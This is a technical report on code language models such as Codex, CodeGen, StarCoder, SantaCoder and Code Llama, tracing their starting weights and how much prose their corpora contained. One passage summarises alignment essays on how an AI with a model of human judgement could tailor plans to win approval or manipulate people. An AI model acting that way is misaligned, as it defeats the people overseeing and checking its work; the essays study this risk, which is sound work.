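# Code language models trained from scratch and how much natural language their training data held

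## Code models, their training data and the question of prose

A code language model is a neural network that generates code. A programmer types the start of a function, or a sentence describing what it should do, and the model generates a continuation. Developers build these models in much the same way as general chatbots, except that most of the training text is source code copied from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Examples include SantaCoder and StarCoder, from the open research collaboration BigCode, and DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

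Programmers write comments, manuals and bug discussions and add licences to their files, and repositories store much of this text alongside the code. A model "trained on code" has therefore also trained on some prose, and the amount varies considerably between models. Some models, such as Codex and Code Llama, also learned from prose outside repositories, because they started as copies of models already trained on general web text.

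### Next-token training

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short strings of characters drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe a 13-billion-parameter code model that reuses the tokenizer from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model trained on web text. They treated code as text because it contains many natural-language comments and its variable and function names are often meaningful words. They also added special tokens for runs of spaces, which are common in indented code.

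The training task is to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every item in the vocabulary, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. For a sequence of N tokens the cost is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \log P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n;\, \Theta)$$

where Θ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the cost (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and moves on to the next batch of text. For StarCoderBase, the first of the two StarCoder models, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, report 250,000 such updates on about 4 million tokens each,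 or one trillion tokens in all. This long first phase is pretraining.

The training loss counts a token in a comment exactly as much as a token in a loop, so prose influences the model's weights roughly in proportion to how many tokens of it there are. Its influence may be somewhat greater than that, because less predictable tokens leave a larger loss for training to reduce. Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* that natural language is much less predictable than code.

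A model is *trained from scratch* if its weights start as random numbers. Before the first update, it has learned nothing about any language, and its predictions are spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. With StarCoder's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, this gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. Whatever the finished model can do must come from its training and the design of the network. The term describes only the starting weights, not the contents of the training data.

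The other choice is *continued pretraining*, which means copying the weights of a finished model and continuing next-token prediction on a new corpus. If the copied model was trained on general web text, the new one is *web-initialized*. StarCoder is a product of continued pretraining but is not web-initialized. Li and colleagues made it by training StarCoderBase, which had started from random weights, on another 35 billion tokens of Python. They call this step fine-tuning, a word that many people keep for teaching a model to follow instructions, but the task was still to predict the next token of source files. Borrowing a tokenizer, as Zheng and colleagues did, doesn't make a model web-initialized either, because a tokenizer is a list of strings with rules for applying it and contains no weights.

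One full pass over the corpus is an *epoch*. Developers often train for several epochs, so a model can process more tokens than its corpus contains. The CodeGeeX corpus held 158 billion tokens and the model processed 850 billion, a little over five epochs. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of that corpus was prose. The model would have trained on 85 billion tokens of prose, but only 15.8 billion of them would have been distinct. Repeating the corpus does not change the proportion of prose.

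The *natural-language share* of a corpus is the proportion of it that is natural language, measured in bytes, characters or tokens. Bytes measure storage, characters measure the text a reader sees, and tokens measure the text as the model processes it in training. Byte and character counts are the same for plain English, where each letter takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three. Token counts depend on the tokenizer. One fitted to web text tends to split code into more tokens than one fitted to code, so the same corpus can have a lower natural-language share in tokens than in bytes.

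### What human language looks like inside a source file

The following Python file is invented. It divides a restaurant bill among the guests.

```
 1  # Copyright (c) 2021 Dana Whitlock
 2  # Released under the MIT License. Keep this notice in all copies.
 3
 4  import math
 5
 6  def split_bill(total, guests):
 7      """Return the amount each guest owes for a shared meal."""
 8      if guests < 1:
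 9          raise ValueError("Nobody is left to pay the bill.")
10      # Round up: restaurants complain when the money is a cent short.
11      return math.ceil(total * 100 / guests) / 100
```

| Lines | What it is | Characters | Human language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Licence header | 99 | Yes |
| 7 | Docstring, a documentation string attached to a function, class or module | 58 | Yes |
| 9, the quoted part | Error message | 33 | Yes |
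| 10 | Comment | 64 | Yes |
| 4, 6, 8, 11 and the rest of 9 | Code | 117 | No, though 38 of these characters are names the programmer chose |

The counts exclude line numbers, indentation and line breaks. The first four rows are *in-file prose*. Python ignores the comments, and deleting the docstring would not change what the function returns. The error message is slightly different because the program prints it. Without those words, the program would still stop at the same point, but the user would not learn why.

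Names are harder to classify. If `split_bill` is replaced with `f` and `guests` with `b` throughout, the computer does the same arithmetic, but a human reader loses most of the clues to its purpose. Casalnuovo and colleagues build on this fact to describe a program as having two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the machine executes, and the natural-language channel, made up mainly of comments and names, explains to other people what the code is for. A reader who meets a function correctly named `quicksort` can skip stepping through it. Their scheme counts the 38 characters of names as natural language. This report excludes them from in-file prose because a name is a word or two with no sentence around it. The exclusion is a convention, and a file stripped of all its comments would still contain English words in its names.

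Such conventions change the result considerably. If all four kinds of prose count, human language makes up 254 of the file's 371 characters, or 68%. If only the docstring and the comment on line 10 count, it makes up 33%. Neither figure is a good guide to real code, because the example fits one of each kind of prose into eleven lines. Researchers sometimes report a *comment-to-code ratio* instead, which divides the characters in comments and docstrings by the characters in code. Here the licence header counts as a comment and the error message as code, which gives 221 to 150, a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio r corresponds to a share of r/(1 + r), so this ratio means that comments and docstrings make up 60% of the file, not 150%.

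The prose in the file is also about something, so a model that has learned a little about debts and shared meals can better predict "bill" after "Nobody is left to pay the", or "complain" after "restaurants". A model would learn almost nothing of this kind from one file, but a corpus holds many millions. Most of their comments concern buffers and configuration settings, so how much a model could learn about people from them is an empirical question.

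Repositories also hold human language in separate documents. These include manuals, usually written in a simple formatting language called Markdown, and issues, which are discussion threads where users report faults. This *standalone prose* can end up in a "code" corpus even if no one adds text from elsewhere.

### Two questions inside one phrase

A developer who describes a model as "trained only on code" may mean that training did not start from the weights of a web-trained model, or that the training files came from code repositories. Either claim can be true without the other, and neither rules out prose in the training data.

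StarCoder started from random weights, yet roughly 20% of its corpus, measured in bytes, came from Markdown files, issues, notebooks and other sources heavy in prose. A web-initialized model, by contrast, can train first on web pages and then on almost pure code. A hypothetical model might train on 300 billion tokens of web text, 95% of it prose, and then on 100 billion tokens of code, 15% of it prose. Its developers could truthfully report that their code corpus was 15% natural language. The *lifetime share* is the natural-language share over every training stage of a model, including the stages of any model it started from. In this example it is 75%, because 300 billion of the 400 billion tokens were prose. For a model trained from scratch on a single corpus, the lifetime share equals the natural-language share of that corpus.

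A dataset's name doesn't show whether a code model was trained from scratch or how much natural language it was trained on. The Pile is a listed source for both CodeGeeX and Salesforce's CodeGen-Multi. It is a public dataset that Zheng and colleagues put at 730 gigabytes of text and about 96 of code. For CodeGeeX, they took only files in 23 programming languages from it. According to Li and colleagues, CodeGen-Multi was trained on the Pile itself and then on additional code. The two models therefore had very different exposure to prose.

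A corpus of programs can contain no human prose, but it has to be made artificially. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on synthetic programs in a small language for moving around a two-dimensional grid. Each program followed a partial specification, given as pairs of grids before and after the program runs. No programmer wrote these programs, so they contain no explanations meant for colleagues. The well-known code models trained mostly on files written by working programmers, which often do include such explanations.

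The distinction matters outside software engineering because some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed building systems that know little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for this in the essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. If an advanced system designs a transit network and engineers like the plans, their approval is decent evidence that the plans are good, provided the system has no model of human judgement. A system with such a model may have produced plans that fit what engineers approve of, which makes their check less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant add that manipulating people is much easier with a good psychological model of them. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version called STEM AI, which would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering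 or mathematics and use transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. However, Hubinger thinks a system that avoids thinking about people can't help align other systems with them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles reveal some information about whoever set them; a commented source file presumably reveals much more.

Code models could help test how much a technical corpus teaches about human affairs, and researchers already credit them with some commonsense and reasoning abilities. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave Codex everyday tasks, such as listing the steps for serving pies on a plate, and argued that models of code handle structured commonsense problems better than models of natural language. The background section of *When Do Program-of-Thoughts Work for Reasoning?*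 (2023) likewise links Codex's advantage over GPT-3 in some reasoning tasks to its training on code. These comparisons may show what code adds to a model already trained on web text, but they can't show what code teaches by itself, since Codex could have learned about pies and plates before its code training began. A model trained from scratch has no such earlier training, but it could still have learned about human affairs from prose in its corpus. Separating the effect of the prose from that of the code requires knowing how much prose the corpus held.

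## Random starting weights and weights taken from a web-trained model

The training section of a code model's paper is the place to check how its training began, because the model's name and size don't show this. "Randomly initialized" means the model was trained from scratch, and "initialized from" an earlier model means continued pretraining. If the paper mentions only another model's architecture, the developers copied the number and arrangement of its layers but may have started with random weights. "Fine-tuned" means they started with trained weights, but a reader still has to find out what data the earlier model was trained on.

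"Trained on code only" is the least reliable phrase, because it can refer to the starting weights or to the corpus. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AlphaCode, InCoder and StarCoder to distinguish them from Codex, which began as a general language model, so the phrase evidently refers to the weights there. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) applies it to most code generation models.

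### Codex and its GPT-3 start

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex. The researchers started with models of up to 12 billion parameters from the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's general text models of 2020, and continued next-token training on Python. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of unique Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB.

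Training ran for 100 billion tokens, probably about two epochs. That estimate is based on a later Python corpus. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reports that this corpus has 71.7 billion tokens in 217 GiB, or about 3.25 bytes per token. Both teams used OpenAI's text tokenizer with extra tokens for runs of spaces. At the same rate, 159 GB is about 49 billion tokens.

Chen and colleagues expected starting from GPT-3 to help, because users give Codex instructions in English and GPT-3 had already learned English well. To their surprise, they saw no improvement over starting without a pretrained model. They suggest that the Python corpus may have been so large that the earlier training no longer made a difference. The models that started from GPT-3 did converge faster, so the team started from GPT-3 in all its later experiments.

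They give no scores alongside this finding, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown. The finding also comes from a project about writing Python. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems they built for it. Each problem has a docstring describing a function, and a solution passes if it gives the right output on a set of test cases. Python files are full of such docstrings, so a model trained from scratch could match Codex on HumanEval and still have learned much less than GPT-3 about subjects other than programming. Rozière and colleagues, by contrast, compared the two starts at 7 billion parameters and report a lower final loss for the model with inherited weights.

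OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on about 300 billion tokens each. If the 12-billion-parameter model behind Codex had the same training, it processed three quarters of its training tokens before the Python stage. The description "159 GB of Python" leaves out this earlier training.

The name Codex has since referred to several different models. Chen and colleagues describe theirs as early versions and say that a distinct production version powered GitHub Copilot, a code-completion product. OpenAI also sold access to Codex models under names such as code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-002. Rozière and colleagues list code-cushman-001 at 12 billion parameters with a HumanEval score of 33.5%, whereas the 12-billion-parameter model in the 2021 paper scored 28.8%, so the two are probably not the same model. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, reports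 that OpenAI, when asked, did not formally confirm how it had trained the versions on sale. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) likewise lists the training data of code-davinci-001 as unknown. Results from querying "Codex" in those years may therefore come from a model trained differently from the one Chen and colleagues documented.

In May 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for a different kind of product. A note added to the company's web page for the original paper, *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), describes the new Codex as a cloud-based agent that works on many software tasks in parallel. Below, Codex means the 2021 model.

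### CodeGen, one stage at a time

Salesforce developed CodeGen without using another company's model, but only CodeGen-NL, a language model trained mostly on English, started from random weights. The two code models, CodeGen-Multi and CodeGen-Mono, came from continuing its training, so they were not trained from scratch, though they are easy to mistake for models that were.

Nijkamp and colleagues trained CodeGen-NL on the Pile, an 825 GiB, mostly English dataset drawn from 22 sources. Code from GitHub makes up 7.6% of the Pile by size. The team then continued training the CodeGen-NL weights on code in six programming languages from BigQuery, a public collection hosted by Google, to produce CodeGen-Multi. Finally, they trained CodeGen-Multi on a large set of Python files they had gathered from GitHub to produce CodeGen-Mono.

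| Model | Starting weights | Corpus | Tokens in corpus | Tokens processed, largest model | HumanEval, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | Random | The Pile | 386 billion, including 32 billion of code | 700 billion | 14.2% |
| CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-NL | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python | 119 billion | 300 billion | 18.3% |
| CodeGen-Mono | CodeGen-Multi | Python | 72 billion | 300 billion | 29.3% |

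The figures for tokens processed are the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size. This assumes that Nijkamp and colleagues counted batches in tokens, as in the GPT-3 settings they mostly followed. On that assumption, the largest CodeGen-Mono processed 1.3 trillion tokens over all its training stages, of which about 643 billion, or 49%, came from the parts of the Pile outside GitHub. For CodeGen-Multi, the share is 64%. These shares are the same at all four model sizes because the batch size changes with the size of the model but not with the training stage.

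These percentages only approximate the share of prose across all of a model's training. The non-GitHub part of the Pile contains some code and mathematics, for instance in dumps of the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which lowers the true share, while comments in the code corpora raise it. Even so, general text made up about half the training of a model usually described as a Python model.

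Later accounts often leave out the order of the training stages. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the CodeGen family as trained on a combination of three datasets, which could equally mean a single mixture. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) calls CodeGen-Multi the "second version" that results from choosing the BigQuery data. Tables of test results cause the same confusion when they list only each model's score and size. Rozière and colleagues compare CodeGen-Multi with CodeGeeX in six programming languages and report similar averages, 13.4% and 11.8% respectively, but the comparison does not show that only CodeGen-Multi started from weights already trained on English text.

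CodeGen-Multi inherited some programming ability as well as English from CodeGen-NL. Before any dedicated code stage, CodeGen-NL could already solve 14% of the HumanEval problems, more than any of the smaller CodeGen-NL models. It had learned this from the code in the Pile, perhaps with help from the technical prose around it. A web-initialized model can therefore start its code stage with some ability to program.

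### CodeGen2 and CodeGen2.5

Salesforce's developers don't say that their next two models continue from CodeGen, though the names suggest it. In *CodeGen2*, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023) trained four models on a permissively licensed subset of The Stack, BigCode's public collection of GitHub code. They don't state the starting weights. The smaller two models, with 1 billion and 3.7 billion parameters, are unlikely to be simple continuations, because no CodeGen model had either size and copied weights normally have to fit the network that receives them. The 7-billion and 16-billion models are close in size to older CodeGen models, so their size doesn't rule out continuation.

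CodeGen2.5 has 7 billion parameters and was trained for 1.4 trillion tokens on StarCoderData, the corpus of source files, commits and issues prepared for StarCoder. The *CodeGen2* paper gives the corpus size as 280 billion tokens and counts the training as five epochs. *CodeGen2.5*, a post by Nijkamp and Hayashi on the Salesforce website, puts an epoch at about 300 billion tokens and the total at more than four epochs, which is consistent with the paper's figures.

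Nijkamp and Hayashi also write in the post that CodeGen2.5 "adopts LLaMA model forward pass". LLaMA is a family of general language models from Meta, and a forward pass is the sequence of calculations that turns input tokens into predictions. Matching it requires the same design but not the same weights, so the remark doesn't imply that Salesforce started from Meta's weights. They say they made this choice so that they could use existing software for running models quickly.

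CodeGen2.5's tokenizer and licence are further signs that it probably started from random weights, though neither the paper nor the post confirms this. On the model's documentation page, *CodeGen2.5-7B-multi*, Salesforce tells users to install OpenAI's tokenizer library, whereas LLaMA uses a different tokenizer. A model's input layer has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so inherited weights are harder to reuse with a new vocabulary. Salesforce also released the model for commercial use, which Meta's licence for the original LLaMA weights did not allow. If CodeGen2.5 did start from random weights, then its Python version, which Salesforce made by further training, has the same kind of history as StarCoder.

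### Code Llama, Lemur and the lifetime share

Rozière and colleagues at Meta initialized each size of Code Llama from the Llama 2 model of the same size and kept Llama 2's tokenizer, apart from a few added tokens. They then trained the models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters on another 500 billion tokens, and the model with 70 billion parameters on another trillion.

| Data | Share of tokens | Epochs | Size on disk |
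|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 85% | 2.03 | 859 GB |
| Natural language related to code | 8% | 1.39 | 78 GB |
| General natural language | 7% | 0.01 | 3.5 TB |

The 8% is material such as questions and answers about programming, with code snippets mixed in. Rozière and colleagues added the 7% to help the model keep the language skills it already had. They used only about a hundredth of the dataset the 7% came from, so they repeated almost none of it, whereas they trained on the code twice.

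Counting both kinds of natural language, the code stage was 15% prose. The lifetime share also needs the earlier stage. *Llama 2* (2023) gives its length as 2 trillion tokens, and Rozière and colleagues put the code in it at 80 billion, or 4%. Where stage *i* contains *T* tokens with a natural-language share *s*, the lifetime share is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i T_i s_i}{\sum_i T_i}$$

For Code Llama 7B, in billions of tokens, this gives

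$$S = \frac{2000 \times 0.96 + 500 \times 0.15}{2000 + 500} = \frac{1920 + 75}{2500} = 79.8\%$$

About four fifths of Code Llama 7B's total training data was natural language. This calculation leaves out a short training stage on about 6 billion tokens of long documents, which would barely change the result.

The least certain input is the figure of 80 billion tokens of code. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* reprints a table of Llama 2's training languages in which 8.38% of the data is labelled "unknown" and described as partly code. That is compatible with a figure of 4% but doesn't confirm it. If the whole unknown category were code, Llama 2 would have trained on about 168 billion tokens of it, and the natural language share of Code Llama's lifetime training would fall to 76%. Treating the programming questions and answers as code instead would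 lower the share to 78%. If a tenth of all the code tokens were comments and docstrings, a proportion chosen only for illustration, counting them as natural language would raise the share to about 82%. These choices change the result little because most of the tokens come from the first stage, which used 2 trillion.

The same method gives 69% for Code Llama 70B, which had the longer code stage. With this data mix, Meta would have needed a code stage of about 2.6 trillion tokens to bring a Llama 2 model down to 50%. That is more than five times as long as Code Llama 7B's code stage.

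In *Lemur*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2023) wanted a model equally good at conversation and programming, to serve as the basis for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They trained Llama 2 70B on a further 90 billion tokens at a code-to-text ratio of 10 to 1, so the added corpus was 90.9% code, a higher proportion than in Code Llama's. Most of the code was in scripting languages from The Stack, and the text came from web pages, Wikipedia, books and similar sources. Prose still made up about 92% of all the data the model was trained on, because 90 billion tokens add little to Llama 2's 2 trillion.

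A lifetime share counts early and late tokens equally, but later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. How much it overwrites depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Developers usually lower the rate for continued training. Nijkamp and colleagues reduced it by almost half for the code stages of their largest CodeGen model. But Rozière and colleagues got their best results by keeping Llama 2's original rate, which allowed larger changes to the inherited weights.

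Scores fell somewhat after the code stage. Xu and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and Lemur scored 64.5%. The drop is larger for Code Llama on TruthfulQA, which uses questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Rozière and colleagues report that the proportion of true and informative answers fell from 33.3% to 26.2% at 7 billion parameters, and from 43.5% to 34.6% at 34 billion. Both models evidently kept a good deal of what Llama 2 had learned. A lifetime share of 80% or 92% measures how much of a model's training data was prose, but it is a poor measure of how much the model remembers.

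### Models that began with random weights

PolyCoder is an early public example of a code model trained from scratch. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, which introduced it, examines which training data suits code models best. The existing open models had been trained either only on GitHub code (CodeParrot and CodeT5) or on the Pile (GPT-Neo and GPT-J). PolyCoder belongs with the GitHub models. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* describes it as a new model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on source code in 12 languages.

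CodeGeeX also started from random weights. It shares a source with CodeGen-NL, the Pile, but its developers used only the program files.

BigCode trained SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the Python, Java and JavaScript parts of The Stack. It then trained StarCoderBase, with 15.5 billion parameters, on many more programming languages. DeepSeek trained the original DeepSeek-Coder models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code with some English and Chinese text.

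Versions of a model that share a name can start from different kinds of weights. The models in DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeek-Coder started from random weights, except for a 7-billion-parameter model labelled v1.5, which the company built by continuing to train its general language model. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, in 2024, DeepSeek took a partly trained copy of its general model DeepSeek-V2, which had processed 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more. The first version of CodeGeeX also started from random weights, but the second builds on ChatGLM2, a general chat model. A finding about the language ability of "DeepSeek-Coder" or "CodeGeeX" is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

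Every size of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, also from 2024, started from the weights of a general, web-trained Qwen2.5 model. Alibaba then trained these models on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, more than ten times as many as in Code Llama's code stage. It reports using up to 18 trillion tokens to pretrain the general models, so the code stage was still the smaller part of the total.

### Coding models since 2025

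Most prominent coding models of 2025 and 2026 whose developers name a parent model are built on a general model. OpenAI's Codex agent launched with codex-1, which the company described as a version of its general reasoning model o3 optimized for software engineering. In the same month, Mistral AI released Devstral, a coding model fine-tuned from its general model Mistral Small 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in early 2026, builds on a general Qwen3-Next base model.

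One reason to start from a general model is that such models now have considerable programming ability before any specialization. Rozière and colleagues wrote in 2023 that open-source code was already a standard part of the training data for general language models. A company that has paid for a general model can specialize it for much less than it would cost to train another from scratch. Newer specialization often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can greatly improve coding while adding few new documents, so a description of the coding stage reveals even less about the text used to train the model.

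Some developers still start from random weights, mainly for small models with a narrow purpose. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained the 4-billion-parameter Mellum from scratch to complete code inside an editor. For studying what a code corpus teaches by itself, models like Mellum and the older BigCode and DeepSeek releases are more useful than the systems that now outperform them.

The table groups the main models by their start. "Earlier corpus" means whatever the inherited weights had trained on.

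| Model | Starting weights | Earlier corpus | Code-stage corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (2021) | GPT-3 family | General web text | 159 GB of Python |
| CodeGen-Multi | CodeGen-NL | The Pile, mostly English | 119 billion tokens in six programming languages |
| CodeGen-Mono | CodeGen-Multi | The Pile, then code in six languages | 72 billion tokens of Python |
| Code Llama | Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens, about 4% code | 500 billion tokens processed (1 trillion for 70B), 85% code |
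| Lemur | Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens, about 4% code | 90 billion tokens, about 91% code |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Partly trained DeepSeek-V2 | 4.2 trillion tokens, general | 6 trillion tokens, code and text |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | Up to 18 trillion tokens, general | About 5.5 trillion tokens, code and text |
| CodeGen2 | Not stated | Not stated | Subset of The Stack |
| CodeGen2.5 | Not stated, probably random | Probably none | StarCoderData, 1.4 trillion tokens processed |
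| PolyCoder | Random | None | GitHub code in 12 languages |
| CodeGeeX (first version) | Random | None | 158 billion tokens in 23 languages |
| SantaCoder | Random | None | Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack |
| StarCoderBase | Random | None | StarCoderData, 1 trillion tokens processed |
| StarCoder | StarCoderBase | StarCoderData | 35 billion further tokens of Python |
| DeepSeek-Coder (first version) | Random | None | 2 trillion tokens, mostly code |

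## Comments, docstrings and other prose inside source files

SantaCoder is useful for studying in-file prose because it was trained from random weights on source files alone, with no Markdown manuals or issues. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) report training the model on 236 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript. Any English the model learned came from the comments, docstrings, strings and names in those files.

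### Separating prose from code

Searching for comment markers is an unreliable way to find comments because the same characters can appear inside strings. The `#` that starts a Python comment also appears in the string `"C# tutorial"`, and the two slashes that often start a JavaScript comment also appear in web addresses. Ben Allal and colleagues instead used tools that follow the grammar of each language.

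For Python they used two modules that come with the language. The `ast` module turns a file into a tree of functions, classes, loops and other statements. A docstring always comes first in its function, class or module, so a script can collect docstrings from that position in the tree. The tree contains no comments, so they used `tokenize` to find them. It splits the file into names, operators, strings and comments and labels each piece. In the restaurant-bill file above, `ast` would find the docstring on line 7, and `tokenize` would find the comments on lines 1, 2 and 10.

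For Java and JavaScript they used Pygments, a program for displaying source code in colour. Pygments labels comments so it can colour them differently from code, and a script can collect the labelled text. According to the documentation of pygount, a line-counting tool built on Pygments, this is more accurate in some cases than searching for comment markers. Java and JavaScript have no docstrings, but Pygments also labels the comments above functions, where programmers put similar descriptions.

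The `ast` module works only on files that it can parse. According to NVIDIA's documentation for *utils.text_utils*, a similar set of functions, extraction fails when a file contains syntax errors. Old code is a likely source of these errors. For example, `print "hello"` is valid in Python 2 but not in Python 3, so a script running on Python 3 can't collect docstrings from a file that contains it. Ben Allal and colleagues don't say how they handled files that failed to parse.

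The count misses some natural language even when extraction works. Error messages, menu labels and help texts are ordinary strings, and neither tool separates them from strings such as file paths. Some Python programmers also write long remarks as strings in the middle of a function, and these are missed because they are not docstrings. Words in function and variable names count as code.

The tools also collect comments that are not prose. Programmers often disable a line of code by turning it into a comment, so `# total = total * 1.2` counts as much as an English sentence of the same length. Other comments are rows of dashes or instructions to a code checker, and docstrings often include sample code. In *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models*, Matskevich and Gordon (2022) examined Python comments from 840 of the most popular projects on GitHub and from 8,422 projects in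 another dataset. They object that much research on comments assumes they are mostly proper English sentences, although little is known about their actual quality. They also point out that comments often contain elements not found in other kinds of text, so extracting information from them takes extra care. A count of comment characters can therefore be too low as a measure of prose, because it omits strings, and too high, because it includes disabled code, and these errors do not necessarily cancel out.

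### What the ratio is a ratio of

A comment-to-code ratio of 80% means that comments make up 44% of the file if the denominator is code alone, by the formula r/(1 + r) given earlier, or 80% if the denominator is the whole file.

Both conventions are in use, though usually with lines instead of characters. SciTools, which makes code-analysis software, divides comment lines by code lines and notes that the result can exceed 1. MathWorks' *Comment Ratio* divides comment lines by all lines that contain code or a comment, so it cannot exceed 100%.

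Ben Allal and colleagues measured a "comment-to-code character ratio" but don't say whether the denominator is the code alone or the whole file. Their results fit the whole file better, although the name suggests code alone, which is how this report uses the term. They considered files with a ratio above 80% to be of poor quality, and filtering them out removed only 2% of the data. With code alone as the denominator, a file would reach that limit when comments made up 44% of it. A short Java class with a licence header and a description of each function can easily have that many comments, and it would be surprising if such files were that rare or that bad. A file that is 80% comments is more likely to be a licence text or a block of disabled code. The restaurant-bill file would fail the 80% limit with code alone as the denominator (a ratio of 150%) and pass it with the whole file (60%).

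The ratio also describes one file at a time. For a corpus, the share is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where file *i* has *n* characters in total, of which *c* are in comments and docstrings. Averaging the shares of the files gives a different result if short and long files differ. Suppose a corpus has one file of 1,000 characters, half of them comments, and one of 9,000 characters, a tenth of them comments. The average of the two shares is 30%, but comments make up only 1,400 of the 10,000 characters, or 14%.

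### SantaCoder's comment filter

Ben Allal and colleagues assumed that good code should be well documented, so they filtered files by their comment-to-code ratio. About 20% of Python and Java files and 45% of JavaScript files had no comments. The filter removed these files and another 3% of the files in each language because their ratio was below 1%. It also removed files with a ratio above 80%.

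| Language | Files with no comments | Volume before | Volume after | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | About 20% | 75.6 GB | 65.6 GB | 13% |
| Java | About 20% | 110 GB | 92.7 GB | 16% |
| JavaScript | About 45% | 82.7 GB | 57.5 GB | 30% |
| Total | | 268 GB | 216 GB | 20% |

In JavaScript, the filter removed about half of the files but only 30% of the bytes. In all three languages, the removed files were on average roughly half as long as the ones that stayed. Consistent with this, Chin and Holmes (2026) found in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* that comments tend to occur in large, complex and hard-to-read code across all the languages and projects they studied. Requiring a minimum level of comments therefore also selects for longer and probably more difficult files.

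The filter can also raise the share of prose, although its purpose was to improve the code. Suppose comments made up 15% of the JavaScript before filtering, or 12.4 GB. The filter removed the files above the upper limit, which were about 2% of the data, or 1.7 GB. If nine tenths of that was comments, that removed 1.5 GB of comments. The other 23.5 GB it removed contained almost none. About 10.9 GB of comments would remain in 57.5 GB of files, or 19%. Under the same assumptions, the share in Python rises only from 15% to 15.2%, because fewer Python files lacked comments and removing the most heavily commented files nearly offset the effect of removing those. So the filter very probably increased the proportion of comments in SantaCoder's JavaScript, but its effect on the Python and Java is uncertain.

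To test the filter, Ben Allal and colleagues trained one model on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data, each for 118 billion tokens. They tested both models on versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems, in all three languages. For these two tests, the scores below are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. In the third test, the model had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly.

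| Test | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, unfiltered | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| HumanEval, filtered | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| MBPP, unfiltered | 67% | 54% | 64% |
| MBPP, filtered | 69% | 52% | 65% |
| Missing line, unfiltered | 42% | 64% | 61% |
| Missing line, filtered | 44% | 62% | 59% |

Python scores improved by two points on every test, but results for Java and JavaScript were mixed. Two points on HumanEval is about three problems, and Ben Allal and colleagues report one training run with the filter and one without, so differences of this size could be chance. All three tests also score code, so they give little evidence of whether extra comments improved the model's English.

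Ben Allal and colleagues ran one test of written English, in which a model received the first line of a Python function and wrote its docstring. The score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences the model's answer shares with the original docstring. The filter raised it from 17.67 to 17.81. They observe that models trained on more Python did better on this test, and the filter also raised Python's share of the corpus from 28% to 30%, so the small gain may come from more Python rather than more comments.

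In one of their examples, a function named `dailymotion_download` took a web address as input. The original docstring was "Downloads Dailymotion videos by URL." and the model trained on the filtered data wrote "Download a video from Dailymotion." The model's sentence is correct English, but most of its content is already in the function's name.

The final SantaCoder model used the comment filter together with stricter removal of near-duplicate files. Ben Allal and colleagues don't report the size of this final corpus. The stricter removal alone also cut the data by about 20%. If it cut the comment-filtered data by the same proportion, about 174 GB remained. At 3 to 3.5 characters per token, SantaCoder's 236 billion training tokens would amount to four or five passes over this data, including its comments.

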